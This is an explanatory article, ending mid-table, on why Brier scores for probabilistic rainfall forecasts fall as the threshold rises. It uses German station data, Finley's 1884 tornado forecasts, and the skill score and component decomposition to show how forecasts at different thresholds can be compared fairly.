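# Comparing probabilistic rainfall forecasts across thresholds: event frequency, Brier scores and skill

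## What is a threshold forecast, and how does the Brier score mark it?

A threshold forecast gives the probability that a quantity will exceed a stated level in a stated period, such as a 30% chance of more than 10 mm of rain tomorrow. Weather services issue these forecasts for rain, wind and temperature, often for several levels at once. A standard measure of how well they match the weather that followed is the Brier score, a mean squared error that Glenn W. Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in 1950. Lower scores are better. The score works well for comparing two forecasters of the same event. It is harder to use for comparing one system's forecasts across several levels of rain, because the size of the score depends on how often the event happens, and heavy rain is much rarer than light rain.

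### From millimetres to yes or no

Rainfall is a continuous quantity, so a gauge may hold 0.0, 3.2 or 41.7 mm after 24 hours. A threshold sorts these amounts into two classes. In *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, Baggio and Muzy (2026) code the result as 1, an *exceedance event*, if the amount reaches the threshold and 0 if it does not. Other studies count only amounts strictly above the threshold, which makes little difference in practice. The code records only whether the amount reached the threshold. With a threshold of 10 mm, a day with 10.4 mm and a day with 60 mm are both coded 1, and a day with 9.8 mm is coded 0.

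Reducing rainfall to a yes-or-no event is crude, but many decisions that depend on rain are also yes-or-no. *Basic ensemble Products*, a user guidance page from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), bases the threshold on the point at which a user must act to limit damage. One of its examples is more than 50 mm of rain in 12 hours.

A probability of heavy rain means little unless the forecaster defines the event by period and place as well as amount. ECMWF's *Consideration of Probability* gives the example of rain above 40 mm in 24 hours. The risk might be 30% on each of three days but 70% for the three days together, or 10% at Brussels Airport but 70% for somewhere in Belgium.

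A forecaster can get the probabilities of exceeding 5, 10, 20 and 30 mm from a single probability distribution for tomorrow's rainfall, which is a curve that spreads a total probability of 1 over all possible amounts. The probability of exceeding a threshold is the part of the distribution above it, so raising the threshold can only lower the probability or leave it the same. Subtraction gives the probability of an amount between two thresholds. For example, if the chance of more than 5 mm is 44% and the chance of more than 10 mm is 30%, the chance of an amount between the two is 14%.

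### Where the probabilities come from

Forecasters usually get this distribution from an *ensemble*, a set of weather model runs. Each run, or *member*, starts from slightly different data about the current state of the atmosphere and, as ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide* describes, evolves a little differently. The spread of the results indicates how predictable the weather is that day. ECMWF and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction have run ensembles operationally since the end of 1992, according to *Gradient-Boosted Mixture Regression Models for Postprocessing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (2024).

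The simplest way to turn an ensemble into a probability is to take the fraction of members that forecast the event. If 34% of the members produce at least 2 mm in 12 hours, ECMWF takes the probability of that event to be 34%. This method does not depend on the kind of model, and *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (2026) uses it for an ensemble from a machine-learning model.

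Counting ensemble members has two weaknesses. The first is that the number of members is limited. With 50 members, the probability moves in steps of 2%, and an event that no member produces gets a probability of zero even though it may well be possible. ECMWF says a forecaster could assign 1–2% in that case, depending on the statistical assumptions and ensemble size.

The second, more serious weakness is that raw ensembles have systematic errors. They may be too wet or too dry on average, and their members are often too close together, so the observed rainfall is outside their range more often than it should be. The stated probabilities then differ from the observed frequencies. In one three-month sample of six-day forecasts in ECMWF's *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, rain above 1 mm in 24 hours followed only about 60% of the time when the ensemble gave it a probability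 of 90%, although the 20% forecasts matched the observed frequency well.

Forecasters correct such errors by *statistical postprocessing*. They learn how past ensembles differed from the rain that fell, and use this relation to convert today's ensemble into a corrected distribution. A widespread method, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), fits a distribution of a chosen mathematical form. *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026) notes that the usual form for temperature is the normal distribution. Rain needs a different form because it cannot be negative and many days have none.

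In *The Zero Degree of Freedom Non-Central Chi Squared Distribution for Ensemble Postprocessing*, Gross and Möller (2024) use a distribution that gives a positive probability to exactly zero rainfall. Its two parameters are λ and σ. The chance of a dry day is e^(−λ/2), and the mean rainfall is σλ. The method computes λ from the mean of the ensemble members and σ from their standard deviation, using four coefficients fitted on a 30-day training period.

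The two routes can differ, as this invented example for a single day shows. Suppose a 50-member ensemble gives the counts in the second column below, and postprocessing turns the same ensemble into a curve of Gross and Möller's type with λ = 2 and σ = 4 mm. The curve has a mean of 8 mm and gives a 37% chance of a dry day.

| Threshold | Members above it | Probability by counting | Probability from the fitted curve |
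|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 25 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 10 mm | 14 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 20 mm | 3 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 30 mm | 0 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

The curve is wider than the ensemble, so it leaves some probability for amounts that no member reached.

Hamill (2026), in *High-resolution Calibrated Probabilistic Hourly Precipitation from a Deterministic Forecast*, trains a neural network to produce the whole distribution, including dry hours, from a single model run instead of an ensemble. One can also skip the distribution and train a model directly on the ones and zeros for a single threshold. Baggio and Muzy compare this direct approach with fitting a full distribution, which gives probabilities for any threshold from a single fit.

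### Marking five days

A single probability forecast is hard to mark. If the forecast was 30% and it rained, the forecaster may have been wrong, or it may have been one of the three days in ten when rain should follow such a forecast. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which maintains a reference site on verification methods, therefore describes checking a set of probability forecasts against their outcomes, recorded as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not.

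The Brier score does this with a squared difference for each forecast. Write fᵢ for the forecast probability in case i, yᵢ for the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and n for the number of cases. Then

BS = (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − yᵢ)²

The best possible value is 0. The worst is 1, which takes complete certainty and complete error in every case. Here are five invented days with a threshold of 5 mm:

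| Day | Forecast probability | Rainfall | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 mm | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 11.2 mm | 1 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 6.4 mm | 1 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2.1 mm | 0 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.3 mm | 0 | 0.04 |

The squared differences add up to 0.94, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.188. Days 3 and 4 contribute 0.85 of the 0.94 because squaring makes an error of 0.7 count 49 times as much as an error of 0.1. The amount of rain affects the score only by determining the outcome, so the score would be the same if day 2 had brought 80 mm.

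The Brier score can also mark a plain "rain" or "no rain" forecast. Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, treats these as completely confident probability forecasts, with a probability of 1 for "rain" and 0 for "no rain". Each forecast then scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, so the average, which is the Brier score, equals the share of wrong forecasts.

### Why the true probability is the best one to state

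In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that would not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way. Under many marking schemes of the time, a forecaster could improve his mark by "hedging" or "playing the system", which meant forecasting something other than what he thought would happen. It was often easier to work out what the scheme favoured than to predict the weather.

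The squared difference has this property, and two lines of algebra are enough to show it. Suppose that the event has probability q and the forecaster states f. With probability q the event happens and costs (1 − f)². With probability 1 − q it fails to happen and the cost is f². The expected score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f²

= (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change the second term, q(1 − q). The first term is a square, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when f = q. If the true probability is 0.3, a forecast of 0.3 has an expected score of 0.21, a forecast of 0.5 has 0.25, and a forecast of 0 has 0.30.

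A score with this property is *proper*, and *strictly proper* if, as here, no other statement does equally well. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, add a caution about q: nobody knows the true probability of rain tomorrow, and two competent forecasters may hold different views of it. Propriety guarantees that each of them gets the best expected score, judged by their own beliefs, from an honest statement. On any single day, though, a reckless forecast of 0 or 1 can score better than a careful one.

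A small change to the score can remove this property. Jolliffe and Stephenson contrast the Brier score with a linear score, which uses the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of the squared difference. If the true probability is 0.3, a forecaster who honestly states 0.3 would expect a linear score of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Stating 0 lowers the expected score to 0.30, which is better. Stating 0 improves the expected score in this way whenever the true probability is below one half. The probability of heavy rain seldom reaches one half, so forecasters would do best under the linear score by stating 0 on nearly every day, and their forecasts would be useless.

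Members of the Weather Bureau's short-range forecasting section were the first to have their precipitation forecasts scored by Brier's method, for six-hour periods. There was some criticism at first, which Brier attributed mostly to misunderstanding, or to disillusionment at how rarely anyone could forecast rain with much confidence. The score has since spread well beyond meteorology. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) reports that the forecasting tournament Good Judgement Open uses it to rate its participants.

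### The base rate and the climatological forecast

A Brier score of 0.188 is hard to judge without a reference forecast to compare it with. The usual reference is the *climatological forecast*, which always gives the base rate as its probability, whatever the season or weather. The *base rate*, p, is the share of cases in which the event happens. In the five days above, it is 2 out of 5, or 0.4.

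The climatological forecast of 0.4 scores 0.16 on each of the three dry days (5 mm or less) and 0.36 on each of the two wet days, so its Brier score over the five days is 0.24. The invented forecaster did better, with 0.188. The algebra of the last section gives the climatological score without a day-by-day calculation. A forecaster who states the same probability c every time has a Brier score of (c − p)² + p(1 − p). This is lowest at c = p, where it equals p(1 − p), which here is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

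Brier worked through a similar case with ten actual forecasts of rain or no rain. Rain followed three of them. His original formula added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones. The ten forecasts scored 0.19 (0.095 on today's scale). A constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.42 (today 0.21). A constant 0.2, which Brier supposed a climatological study might have suggested in advance, would have scored slightly worse, at 0.44 (today 0.22). In practice, a forecaster cannot know the coming period's frequency and has to estimate it from earlier records, which can lead to this kind of small loss.

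The Brier skill score expresses the comparison with a reference such as the climatological forecast as a single ratio.

### Comparing forecasters, and comparing thresholds

Two forecasters who face the same events can be compared without any of this apparatus. They had the same days, threshold and outcomes, so the weather was equally easy or hard for both, and the one with the lower average score made the better forecasts. Ziegel, in *Proper scoring rules*, adds the condition that the score must be proper. Jolliffe and Stephenson likewise accept ranking systems by comparing their scores in pairs, even without agreement on what counts as "skill". The sample must also be large enough for the difference to be more than luck.

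Gross and Möller, for example, compared three postprocessing methods for 24-hour rainfall at 12 German stations. For rain above 5 mm, the chi-squared method described earlier had a Brier score of 0.069. A rival method, which fits a different distribution to the same ensembles, scored 0.075, so the chi-squared method forecast this event better.

The chi-squared method has a Brier score of 0.007 for rain above 30 mm, about a tenth of its score for rain above 5 mm at the same stations and over the same days. Lower scores are better. Is the method better at forecasting heavy rain?

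## Why does the Brier score fall as the threshold rises?

The Brier score averages squared errors over every day, and on most days heavy rain is so unlikely that almost anyone can get a small error by forecasting a probability near zero. As the threshold rises, these easy days make up more of the average and the score falls, so the tenfold drop is not evidence that the forecasts are better.

### Rain at 12 German stations

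Gross and Möller used 24-hour rainfall totals from January 2010 to January 2012 and ECMWF's 50-member ensemble forecasts for the day ahead. They chose 12 of 155 stations by average rainfall, taking the three driest, the three wettest and six near the middle. Artern, the driest, averaged 1.5 mm a day, and the Zugspitze, Germany's highest mountain, averaged 5.5 mm. They used the first 30 days only for training, which left 731 days at each station, or 8772 cases in total. About 4% of the original records were missing, and they filled the gaps with statistical estimates, so a few of the "observed" events may be estimates.

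Of the three postprocessing methods, Chi0 is the chi-squared method from the last section, CSG0 uses a gamma distribution shifted to the left, and GEV0 uses a generalized extreme value distribution. The distributions in CSG0 and GEV0 can extend below zero, but rainfall cannot, so both methods assign any probability below zero to exactly zero, as the chance of a dry day.

Rain exceeded 5 mm in 1380 of the 8772 cases (15.7%), 10 mm in 690 (7.9%), 20 mm in 201 (2.3%) and 30 mm in 76 (0.9%). The events are nested, so a day with 35 mm counts at all four thresholds. These percentages are base rates for the sample, not for Germany as a whole, because the sample deliberately includes the wettest and driest stations.

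### What the climatological forecast scores

A forecaster who states the base rate p every day scores p(1 − p), as the last section showed. Each event adds (1 − p)² to a total, each non-event adds p², and the score is that total divided by the 8772 cases. At 5 mm, the 1380 events add 0.71 each and the 7392 non-events add 0.025 each, so the total is about 1163 and the score is 0.133. At 30 mm, the 76 events add 0.98 each, but the 8696 non-events add less than 0.0001 each, so the total is only about 75 and the score is 0.0086. The score at 30 mm is about 15 times lower, even though the forecaster knows equally little about tomorrow's weather in both cases.

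The product p(1 − p) is highest at p = 0.5 and falls equally on both sides. Raising the threshold therefore lowers p(1 − p) only once the event happens less than half the time. At a very wet place, where most days exceed a low threshold, raising that threshold would at first increase the score. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives the example of a dry place where it rains on one day in ten, so the score to beat is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Where it rains on half of all days, the same formula gives 0.25.

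For heavy rain, p is small, so 1 − p is close to 1 and the climatological score, p(1 − p), is nearly equal to p. Halving the number of events then nearly halves the score. In the German data, the number of events halves exactly between the 5 mm and 10 mm thresholds, and the climatological score falls from 0.133 to 0.0725.

Easy cases can lower any forecaster's score in the same way. A verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives forecasts of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season as an example of high quality with little value. Adding 8772 such days, all dry and all with a forecast of 0%, to the German sample would halve Chi0's score for rain above 5 mm, from 0.069 to about 0.035, without changing any forecast for Germany.

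### Always forecasting 0%

A forecaster could ignore even the base rate and forecast 0% every day. This forecast scores 0 when the event doesn't happen and 1 when it does, so its Brier score is p, which is worse than the climatological score by p². The difference is 0.025 at 5 mm but less than 0.0001 at 30 mm, where the two forecasts are practically the same.

To set real forecasts beside these two, one has to rebuild their scores, because Gross and Möller publish three components for each threshold instead of the score itself. Miscalibration (MCB) is the loss from stated probabilities that differ from observed frequencies. The discrimination component (DSC) is the gain from separating likelier cases from less likely ones. Uncertainty (UNC) is p(1 − p). The score is

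BS = MCB − DSC + UNC

For Chi0 this gives 0.00157 − 0.0651 + 0.133 = 0.069 at 5 mm, and 0.00078 − 0.00262 + 0.00859 = 0.00675 at 30 mm. The other scores follow in the same way:

| Threshold | Always 0% | Climatological forecast | GEV0 | CSG0 | Chi0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.157 | 0.133 | 0.075 | 0.070 | 0.069 |
| 10 mm | 0.0787 | 0.0725 | 0.0450 | 0.0426 | 0.0415 |
| 20 mm | 0.0229 | 0.0224 | 0.0170 | 0.0167 | 0.0157 |
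| 30 mm | 0.00866 | 0.00859 | 0.00754 | 0.00721 | 0.00675 |

The ranking within each row is sensible, with the constant 0% forecast worst, the climatological forecast barely or somewhat better, and all three real methods ahead of both. But comparing scores between rows gives absurd results. A constant 0% forecast for rain above 30 mm scores 0.0087, an eighth of the best method's score at 5 mm. The same forecast at 20 mm also scores lower than Chi0 does at 5 or 10 mm. According to CAWCR's guide, the rarer the event, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without skill.

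In the table, Chi0's Brier score falls by a factor of ten between 5 and 30 mm. The climatological score falls by a factor of 15, even though the climatological forecast is no more skilful at 30 mm than at 5 mm, so the drop in Chi0's score does not show that it forecasts heavier rain better.

Meteorologists met this problem long before the Brier score existed. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, report that John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps made 2803 yes-or-no tornado forecasts in the spring of 1884 and got 2708 of them (96.6%) right. Tornadoes occurred in only 51 of the cases, so forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is the share of wrong forecasts, so Finley would have scored 0.034 and the constant "no" 0.018.

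Finley scored worse than the constant "no" on the same cases because his "yes" counts as a probability of 100%, and only 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts came true. His forecasts were still informative, since 28 is about 15 times as many as he could have expected by chance. If he had stated 28% instead of "yes" and 0.9% instead of "no", which are the frequencies that followed each forecast, he would have scored 0.0153. This is better than both the constant "no" and the climatological forecast, which scores 0.0179. Finley could only have known these percentages afterwards, but the calculation shows that his worse result came from overstated certainty rather than a fault in the score.

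### Differences between methods shrink too

A low climatological score also brings the scores of good and bad forecasts closer together. At 30 mm, the climatological forecast scores 0.0086 and a perfect forecast scores zero. The scores of any two methods at least as good as climatology can differ by no more than 0.0086, so they will look almost equal even if one method is clearly better.

Chi0's lead over the other two methods shows this. The table gives each lead as a raw difference in Brier score and then as a share of p(1 − p). Baggio and Muzy also divide their scores for rare events by p(1 − p).

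| Threshold | Lead over GEV0 | As a share of p(1 − p) | Lead over CSG0 | As a share of p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.0054 | 0.040 | 0.0006 | 0.004 |
| 10 mm | 0.0034 | 0.047 | 0.0011 | 0.015 |
| 20 mm | 0.0013 | 0.058 | 0.0010 | 0.044 |
| 30 mm | 0.0008 | 0.092 | 0.0005 | 0.054 |

As the threshold rises, the raw difference in Brier score between Chi0 and GEV0 shrinks almost to zero, but Chi0's advantage as a share of the climatological score more than doubles. Its relative advantage over CSG0 grows even more, from almost nothing at 5 mm to a clear lead at 20 and 30 mm. Gross and Möller, who also checked how well the forecast probabilities matched the observed frequencies, likewise found Chi0's most noticeable improvement at the larger amounts. The size of the lead at 30 mm is uncertain because it depends on only 76 events.

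The raw lead at 30 mm could hardly have been large, because even a perfect forecaster, giving 100% before each of the 76 events and 0% otherwise, would have led GEV0 by only 0.0075. That is not much more than Chi0's lead of 0.0054 over GEV0 at 5 mm with ordinary forecasts.

Rounding can hide such small differences. To two decimals, all three methods score 0.01 at 30 mm, and so does a constant forecast of 0%. Small differences are also hard to see on a graph. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) compares GraphCast-GFS, a machine-learning weather model, with HRRR, a conventional high-resolution model, by plotting their mean Brier scores against the rainfall threshold. Above 30 mm the graphs switch to a logarithmic axis, which makes the models' ranking easier to see. Because Brier scores shrink as the threshold rises, the light-rain thresholds supply most of the total in any measure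 that adds up the scores over many thresholds.

### Even a perfect forecaster scores lower

The Brier score also falls for a forecaster who always knows the true probability, as it did for the constant forecasts and the imperfect real methods above. On the invented day in the last section, the fitted curve gave chances of 44%, 30%, 13% and 6% for rain above 5, 10, 20 and 30 mm. A forecaster who states the true probability q has an expected score of q(1 − q), so if the curve is exactly right, the four expected scores are 0.25, 0.21, 0.11 and 0.06. All four come from one forecast for one day, and no other forecast could have a lower expected score at any of the thresholds.

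The same holds on average over many days. Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, proves that the expected score of perfect forecasts can never exceed p(1 − p), with p here the average of the true probabilities. The proof is short. The average of q(1 − q) is the average of q minus the average of q². The average of q² is at least p², and it exceeds p² by the variance of q, which measures how much the true probability differs from day to day. The perfect forecaster's expected score is therefore

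p(1 − p) − Var(q)

This lies between 0 and p(1 − p), so when the event becomes rare the perfect forecaster's score has to become small too.

Hoessly also compares how a change in the event's probability and a forecasting error affect the expected Brier score. If the true probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the forecaster correctly follows it, the expected score worsens by 0.07. If the true probability stays at 0.1 but the forecaster states 0.2, the expected score worsens by only 0.01, one-seventh as much.

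Hoessly writes for medical researchers, who use the Brier score to judge predictions of disease and can make the same mistake when they compare a rare condition with a common one. To demonstrate it, Hoessly took data from a US health survey of 2007–2008 and fitted one model for osteoporosis, which 7% of the people had, and another for smoking, which 26.3% did. Hoessly then treated each person's fitted risk as the true risk and drew simulated outcomes from it, repeating this 5000 times. Real patients' true risks are unknown, but in a simulation one can compare perfect predictions with predictions that are wrong by a chosen amount. With 1000 people in each run, the median Brier scores were:

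| Prediction | Osteoporosis (7%) | Smoking (26.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 0.054 | 0.168 |
| True risk plus 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.178 |

The biased osteoporosis model gives an average risk of about 17% for a condition that 7% of people have, yet its Brier score of 0.064 is far lower than the perfect smoking model's 0.168. The gap is too large to be due to chance, since 95% of the runs scored between 0.057 and 0.073 for the osteoporosis model and between 0.156 and 0.181 for the smoking model. Giving everyone a 7% risk of osteoporosis would score p(1 − p), or about 0.065, so the biased model did hardly better than that.

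Raw scores are not necessarily comparable even when base rates are equal. In two further simulations, the event happened half the time on average. In the first, the true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and predictions with random errors of up to 0.2 had a median score of 0.179. In the second, more of the true risks were near one half, and perfect predictions scored 0.200. The perfect predictions scored worse because the risks in the second simulation varied less, which left forecasters less variation to predict. Similarly, if two regions both get more than 10 mm of rain on 8% of days, but from large fronts in one and scattered thunderstorms in the other, equally good forecasters would probably get different scores.

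### Which raw scores can be compared

To compare rainfall forecasts on the same events, the threshold, accumulation period, places and days must all match. Gross and Möller warn that scores at different thresholds have entirely different magnitudes, and they compare only methods that predict the same event. If one service's archive is missing a few stormy days, those days must also be removed from the other service's record, or the first service will benefit from the gap.

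Brier scores from different regions are hard to compare even when the threshold is the same. At Aachen, one of the 12 German stations, Chi0 scored 0.089 for rain above 5 mm, against 0.069 for all stations together. The event was a little rarer at Aachen, with a base rate of 13%, which alone would suggest a lower score. Aachen's weather may have been harder to forecast in those two years, or the method may work less well there, but we can't tell which from the raw scores. Forecasts for Aachen are much easier to compare with each other because they cover the same event on the same days. The unprocessed ensemble scored 0.086 there, slightly better than Chi0.

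Seasons and years differ in the same way. Suppose rain above 10 mm falls on 10% of days in a wet year and 6% in a dry one. The climatological score drops from 0.090 to 0.056, so a service that publishes its raw score every year could report a large improvement without having changed anything. *Radar Maxima* (2025), which evaluates forecasts of heavy hourly rain, compares the Brier score with that of a reference forecast because some weather regimes are harder to forecast than others. Its reference is the event frequency during the study period.

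MacKay doubts that even dividing by the climatological score is enough, and concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores for sets of events with different frequencies. The division gives a wet place and a dry place the same baseline, but it also changes the penalty for a mistake. A forecast probability that is wrong by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score in both places. After the division, the increase is 0.04 where it rains on half of all days and 0.11 where it rains on one day in ten.

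## What do the skill score and the components correct?

Forecasters have two standard tools for dealing with the shrinking scale of the Brier score. One is the Brier skill score, and the other is the split of the Brier score into miscalibration (MCB), discrimination (DSC) and uncertainty (UNC). With the climatological forecast as the reference, the skill score is the forecaster's net gain, DSC minus MCB, divided by UNC.

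### Grouping equal forecasts

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the original decomposition in 1973. It puts all days with the same forecast probability into one group. Suppose a forecaster uses only three probabilities for rain above 5 mm, with these results over 100 invented days:

| Forecast | Days | Days with the event | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 |
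| 0.8 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 |

The event happened on 20 of the 100 days, so the base rate is 0.2. Within each group the forecast is constant, and a constant forecast c scores (c − p)² + p(1 − p), as the first section showed. Write Fₖ for the forecast in group k, gₖ for the observed frequency in that group and wₖ for the group's share of all days. Averaging over the groups gives

BS = Σ wₖ(Fₖ − gₖ)² + Σ wₖgₖ(1 − gₖ)

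The first sum is the miscalibration, MCB. It is zero if every forecast probability equals the observed frequency of the event after that forecast. Here it is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.010. Most of this comes from the 80% forecasts, after which the event happened only 60% of the time.

The second sum is the score the forecaster would have had by stating the observed frequencies. The last section's algebra for the perfect forecaster applies here too:

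Σ wₖgₖ(1 − gₖ) = p(1 − p) − Σ wₖ(gₖ − p)²

The sum on the right is the discrimination component, DSC. It is zero if the event is equally frequent after every forecast, and it reaches its maximum, p(1 − p), if every group is either all events or all non-events. In the example it is 0.6 × 0.15² + 0.2 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.046. With UNC = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.160, the full result is

BS = MCB − DSC + UNC = 0.010 − 0.046 + 0.160 = 0.124

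Scoring the 100 days one by one also gives 0.124.

A forecaster can reduce miscalibration by relabelling the forecasts, for example by saying 60% wherever the old method said 80%. Relabelling cannot raise DSC, because the same days stay grouped together. To raise DSC, the forecaster needs better information about the weather.

Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884 are a real example with only two groups, "yes" and "no". Their MCB is 0.0186, their DSC 0.0025 and their UNC 0.0179. His overstated certainty raised his Brier score about seven times as much as separating dangerous cases from safe ones lowered it.

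Siegert (2017), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, reaches the same result more simply, using the scores of three forecasts. In the 100-day example, the original forecasts score 0.124, the relabelled ones 0.114 and the climatological forecast 0.160. MCB is the original score minus the relabelled score (0.010), DSC is the climatological score minus the relabelled score (0.046), and UNC is the climatological score. This version works with any method of relabelling, or *recalibration*, so it also suits forecasts whose values seldom repeat.

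### The trouble with bins

After postprocessing, almost every day has a different forecast probability, such as 0.2317 or 0.2402. Grouping equal forecasts then leaves one day in each group, so each group's observed frequency is either 0 or 1. MCB then equals the Brier score and DSC equals UNC, as if the forecaster had separated events from non-events perfectly.

The usual solution is to group similar forecasts into *bins*, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. *Two extra components in the Brier score decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) notes that early studies grouped forecasts by the exact probability issued and that bins became common later.

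With bins, the components no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, because the forecasts in a bin differ from their average. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sorted ten years of forecasts for Dresden into ten bins. Each forecast gave the probability that the next day's maximum temperature would be more than 5°C above the seasonal normal. The components added up to 0.0875, but the Brier score was 0.0868. The gap of 0.0007 is large compared with the estimated miscalibration, which was only 0.0009.

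The results also depend on where the bins begin and end. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, examined rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016. They drew reliability diagrams, which plot observed frequency against forecast probability. For the same postprocessed forecasts, 9, 10 and 11 equally wide bins gave drastically different diagrams. Diagrams with equal numbers of forecasts in each bin are often unstable too, and the instability also affects the estimated miscalibration.

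### Recalibration by monotone regression

Dimitriadis and colleagues let the data determine the bins. Their only assumption is that a higher forecast should not go with a lower event frequency. Among all relabellings that respect this order, they choose the one with the best Brier score. Statisticians call this *isotonic* or monotone regression, and a simple procedure, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, finds the answer. Ten invented days show how it works:

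| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recalibrated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The algorithm goes through the days in order of forecast probability. The event happened on the day with a forecast of 0.20 but not on the day with 0.30. This breaks the rising order, so the algorithm pools the two days and gives both their average outcome, 0.5. The next day's outcome, 0, is below 0.5, so that day joins the pool and the average falls to one third. Another dry day lowers it to 0.25. The event happened on the day with a forecast of 0.60, and its outcome, 1, is above 0.25, so that day starts a new pool, which the dry day at 0.70 then joins. The final pools are the bins, and each day's recalibrated probability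 is the event frequency in its bin.

The components then follow from three scores, as in Siegert's version. The original forecasts score 0.1835, the recalibrated forecasts score 0.125 and the base rate of 0.3 scores 0.21. This gives MCB = 0.1835 − 0.125 = 0.0585, DSC = 0.21 − 0.125 = 0.085 and UNC = 0.21, and MCB − DSC + UNC equals the original score of 0.1835.

Neither MCB nor DSC can be negative under this method, because monotone regression finds the best score among all relabellings that never reverse the order of the forecasts. These relabellings include leaving the forecasts unchanged and replacing them all with the base rate, so neither can score better than the regression. If the observed frequencies already rise with the forecasts, as in the 100-day example, the method gives the same components as Murphy's.

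Monotone regression sets the number of bins from the data, so two people with the same data get the same answer. The bins can be wide. At Niamey, the algorithm pooled all raw ensemble forecasts between 17% and 38%, after which it rained 12.5% of the time, and all those between 40% and 81%, after which it rained 48.1% of the time. In simulations with known true probabilities, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that monotone regression estimated the frequencies more accurately than fixed bins in nearly every setting. Using a few wide fixed bins was slightly more accurate only when the true frequency hardly changed with the forecast.

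Monotone regression also cannot give every day its own bin. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026) proved in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* that n yes-or-no outcomes can produce at most about 0.88 × n^(2/3) different recalibrated values. For the 8772 German cases, that is about 375. For rain above 30 mm the limit is much lower, because each value above zero must come from a bin that contains at least one of the 76 events.

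### The Brier skill score

The Brier skill score (BSS) measures how much of a reference forecast's score a forecaster has eliminated:

BSS = 1 − BS/BS of the reference

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, a forecast as good as the reference has a score of 0, and a worse one has a negative score. For the five days in the first section, the skill score is 1 − 0.188/0.24 = 0.22.

If the reference is the base rate of the same sample, its Brier score is UNC. Substituting the components for BS gives

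BSS = 1 − (MCB − DSC + UNC)/UNC

= (DSC − MCB)/UNC

Baggio and Muzy use the same formula for rare exceedance events. A forecast beats the base rate only if it gains more from discrimination than it loses through miscalibration. In the 100-day example, the skill score is (0.046 − 0.010)/0.160 = 0.225.

One can also divide each component by UNC. ECMWF's *Brier: precipitation*, a guide page from 2004, calls DSC/UNC the resolution skill score. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the skill score the forecasts would have if their miscalibration were zero.

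The forecasts for Niamey show why the components are worth having as well as the skill score. UNC is 0.244 for all four methods:

| Forecast | Brier score | MCB | DSC | BSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ECMWF ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | −0.09 |
| Extended climatology | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.04 |
| Postprocessed ensemble | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.05 |
| Statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.16 |

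The raw ensemble's skill score was negative, so it did worse than the reference forecast. Yet it separated rainy days from dry ones better than the postprocessed ensemble did, with a discrimination component (DSC) of 0.044 against 0.030. Its probabilities were badly calibrated, which is easier to correct than poor discrimination. The statistical model, which used past observations rather than a weather model, was best on both discrimination and calibration.

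One advantage of the skill score over its components is that it does not depend on the recalibration method. Siegert illustrates this with 27 years of forecasts of whether Europe's summer would be warmer than the one before. Recalibration with five bins gave an MCB of 0.022 and a DSC of 0.125, while a smooth curve gave 0.010 and 0.113. Both components were 0.012 lower with the curve, so their difference and the skill score of 0.42 stayed the same.

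### The German forecasts on a common scale

Gross and Möller calculated their components by monotone regression. The table divides those of their chi-squared method, Chi0, by UNC, which it takes from the event counts:

| Threshold | MCB | DSC | UNC | MCB/UNC | DSC/UNC | BSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.00157 | 0.0651 | 0.1326 | 0.012 | 0.491 | 0.479 |
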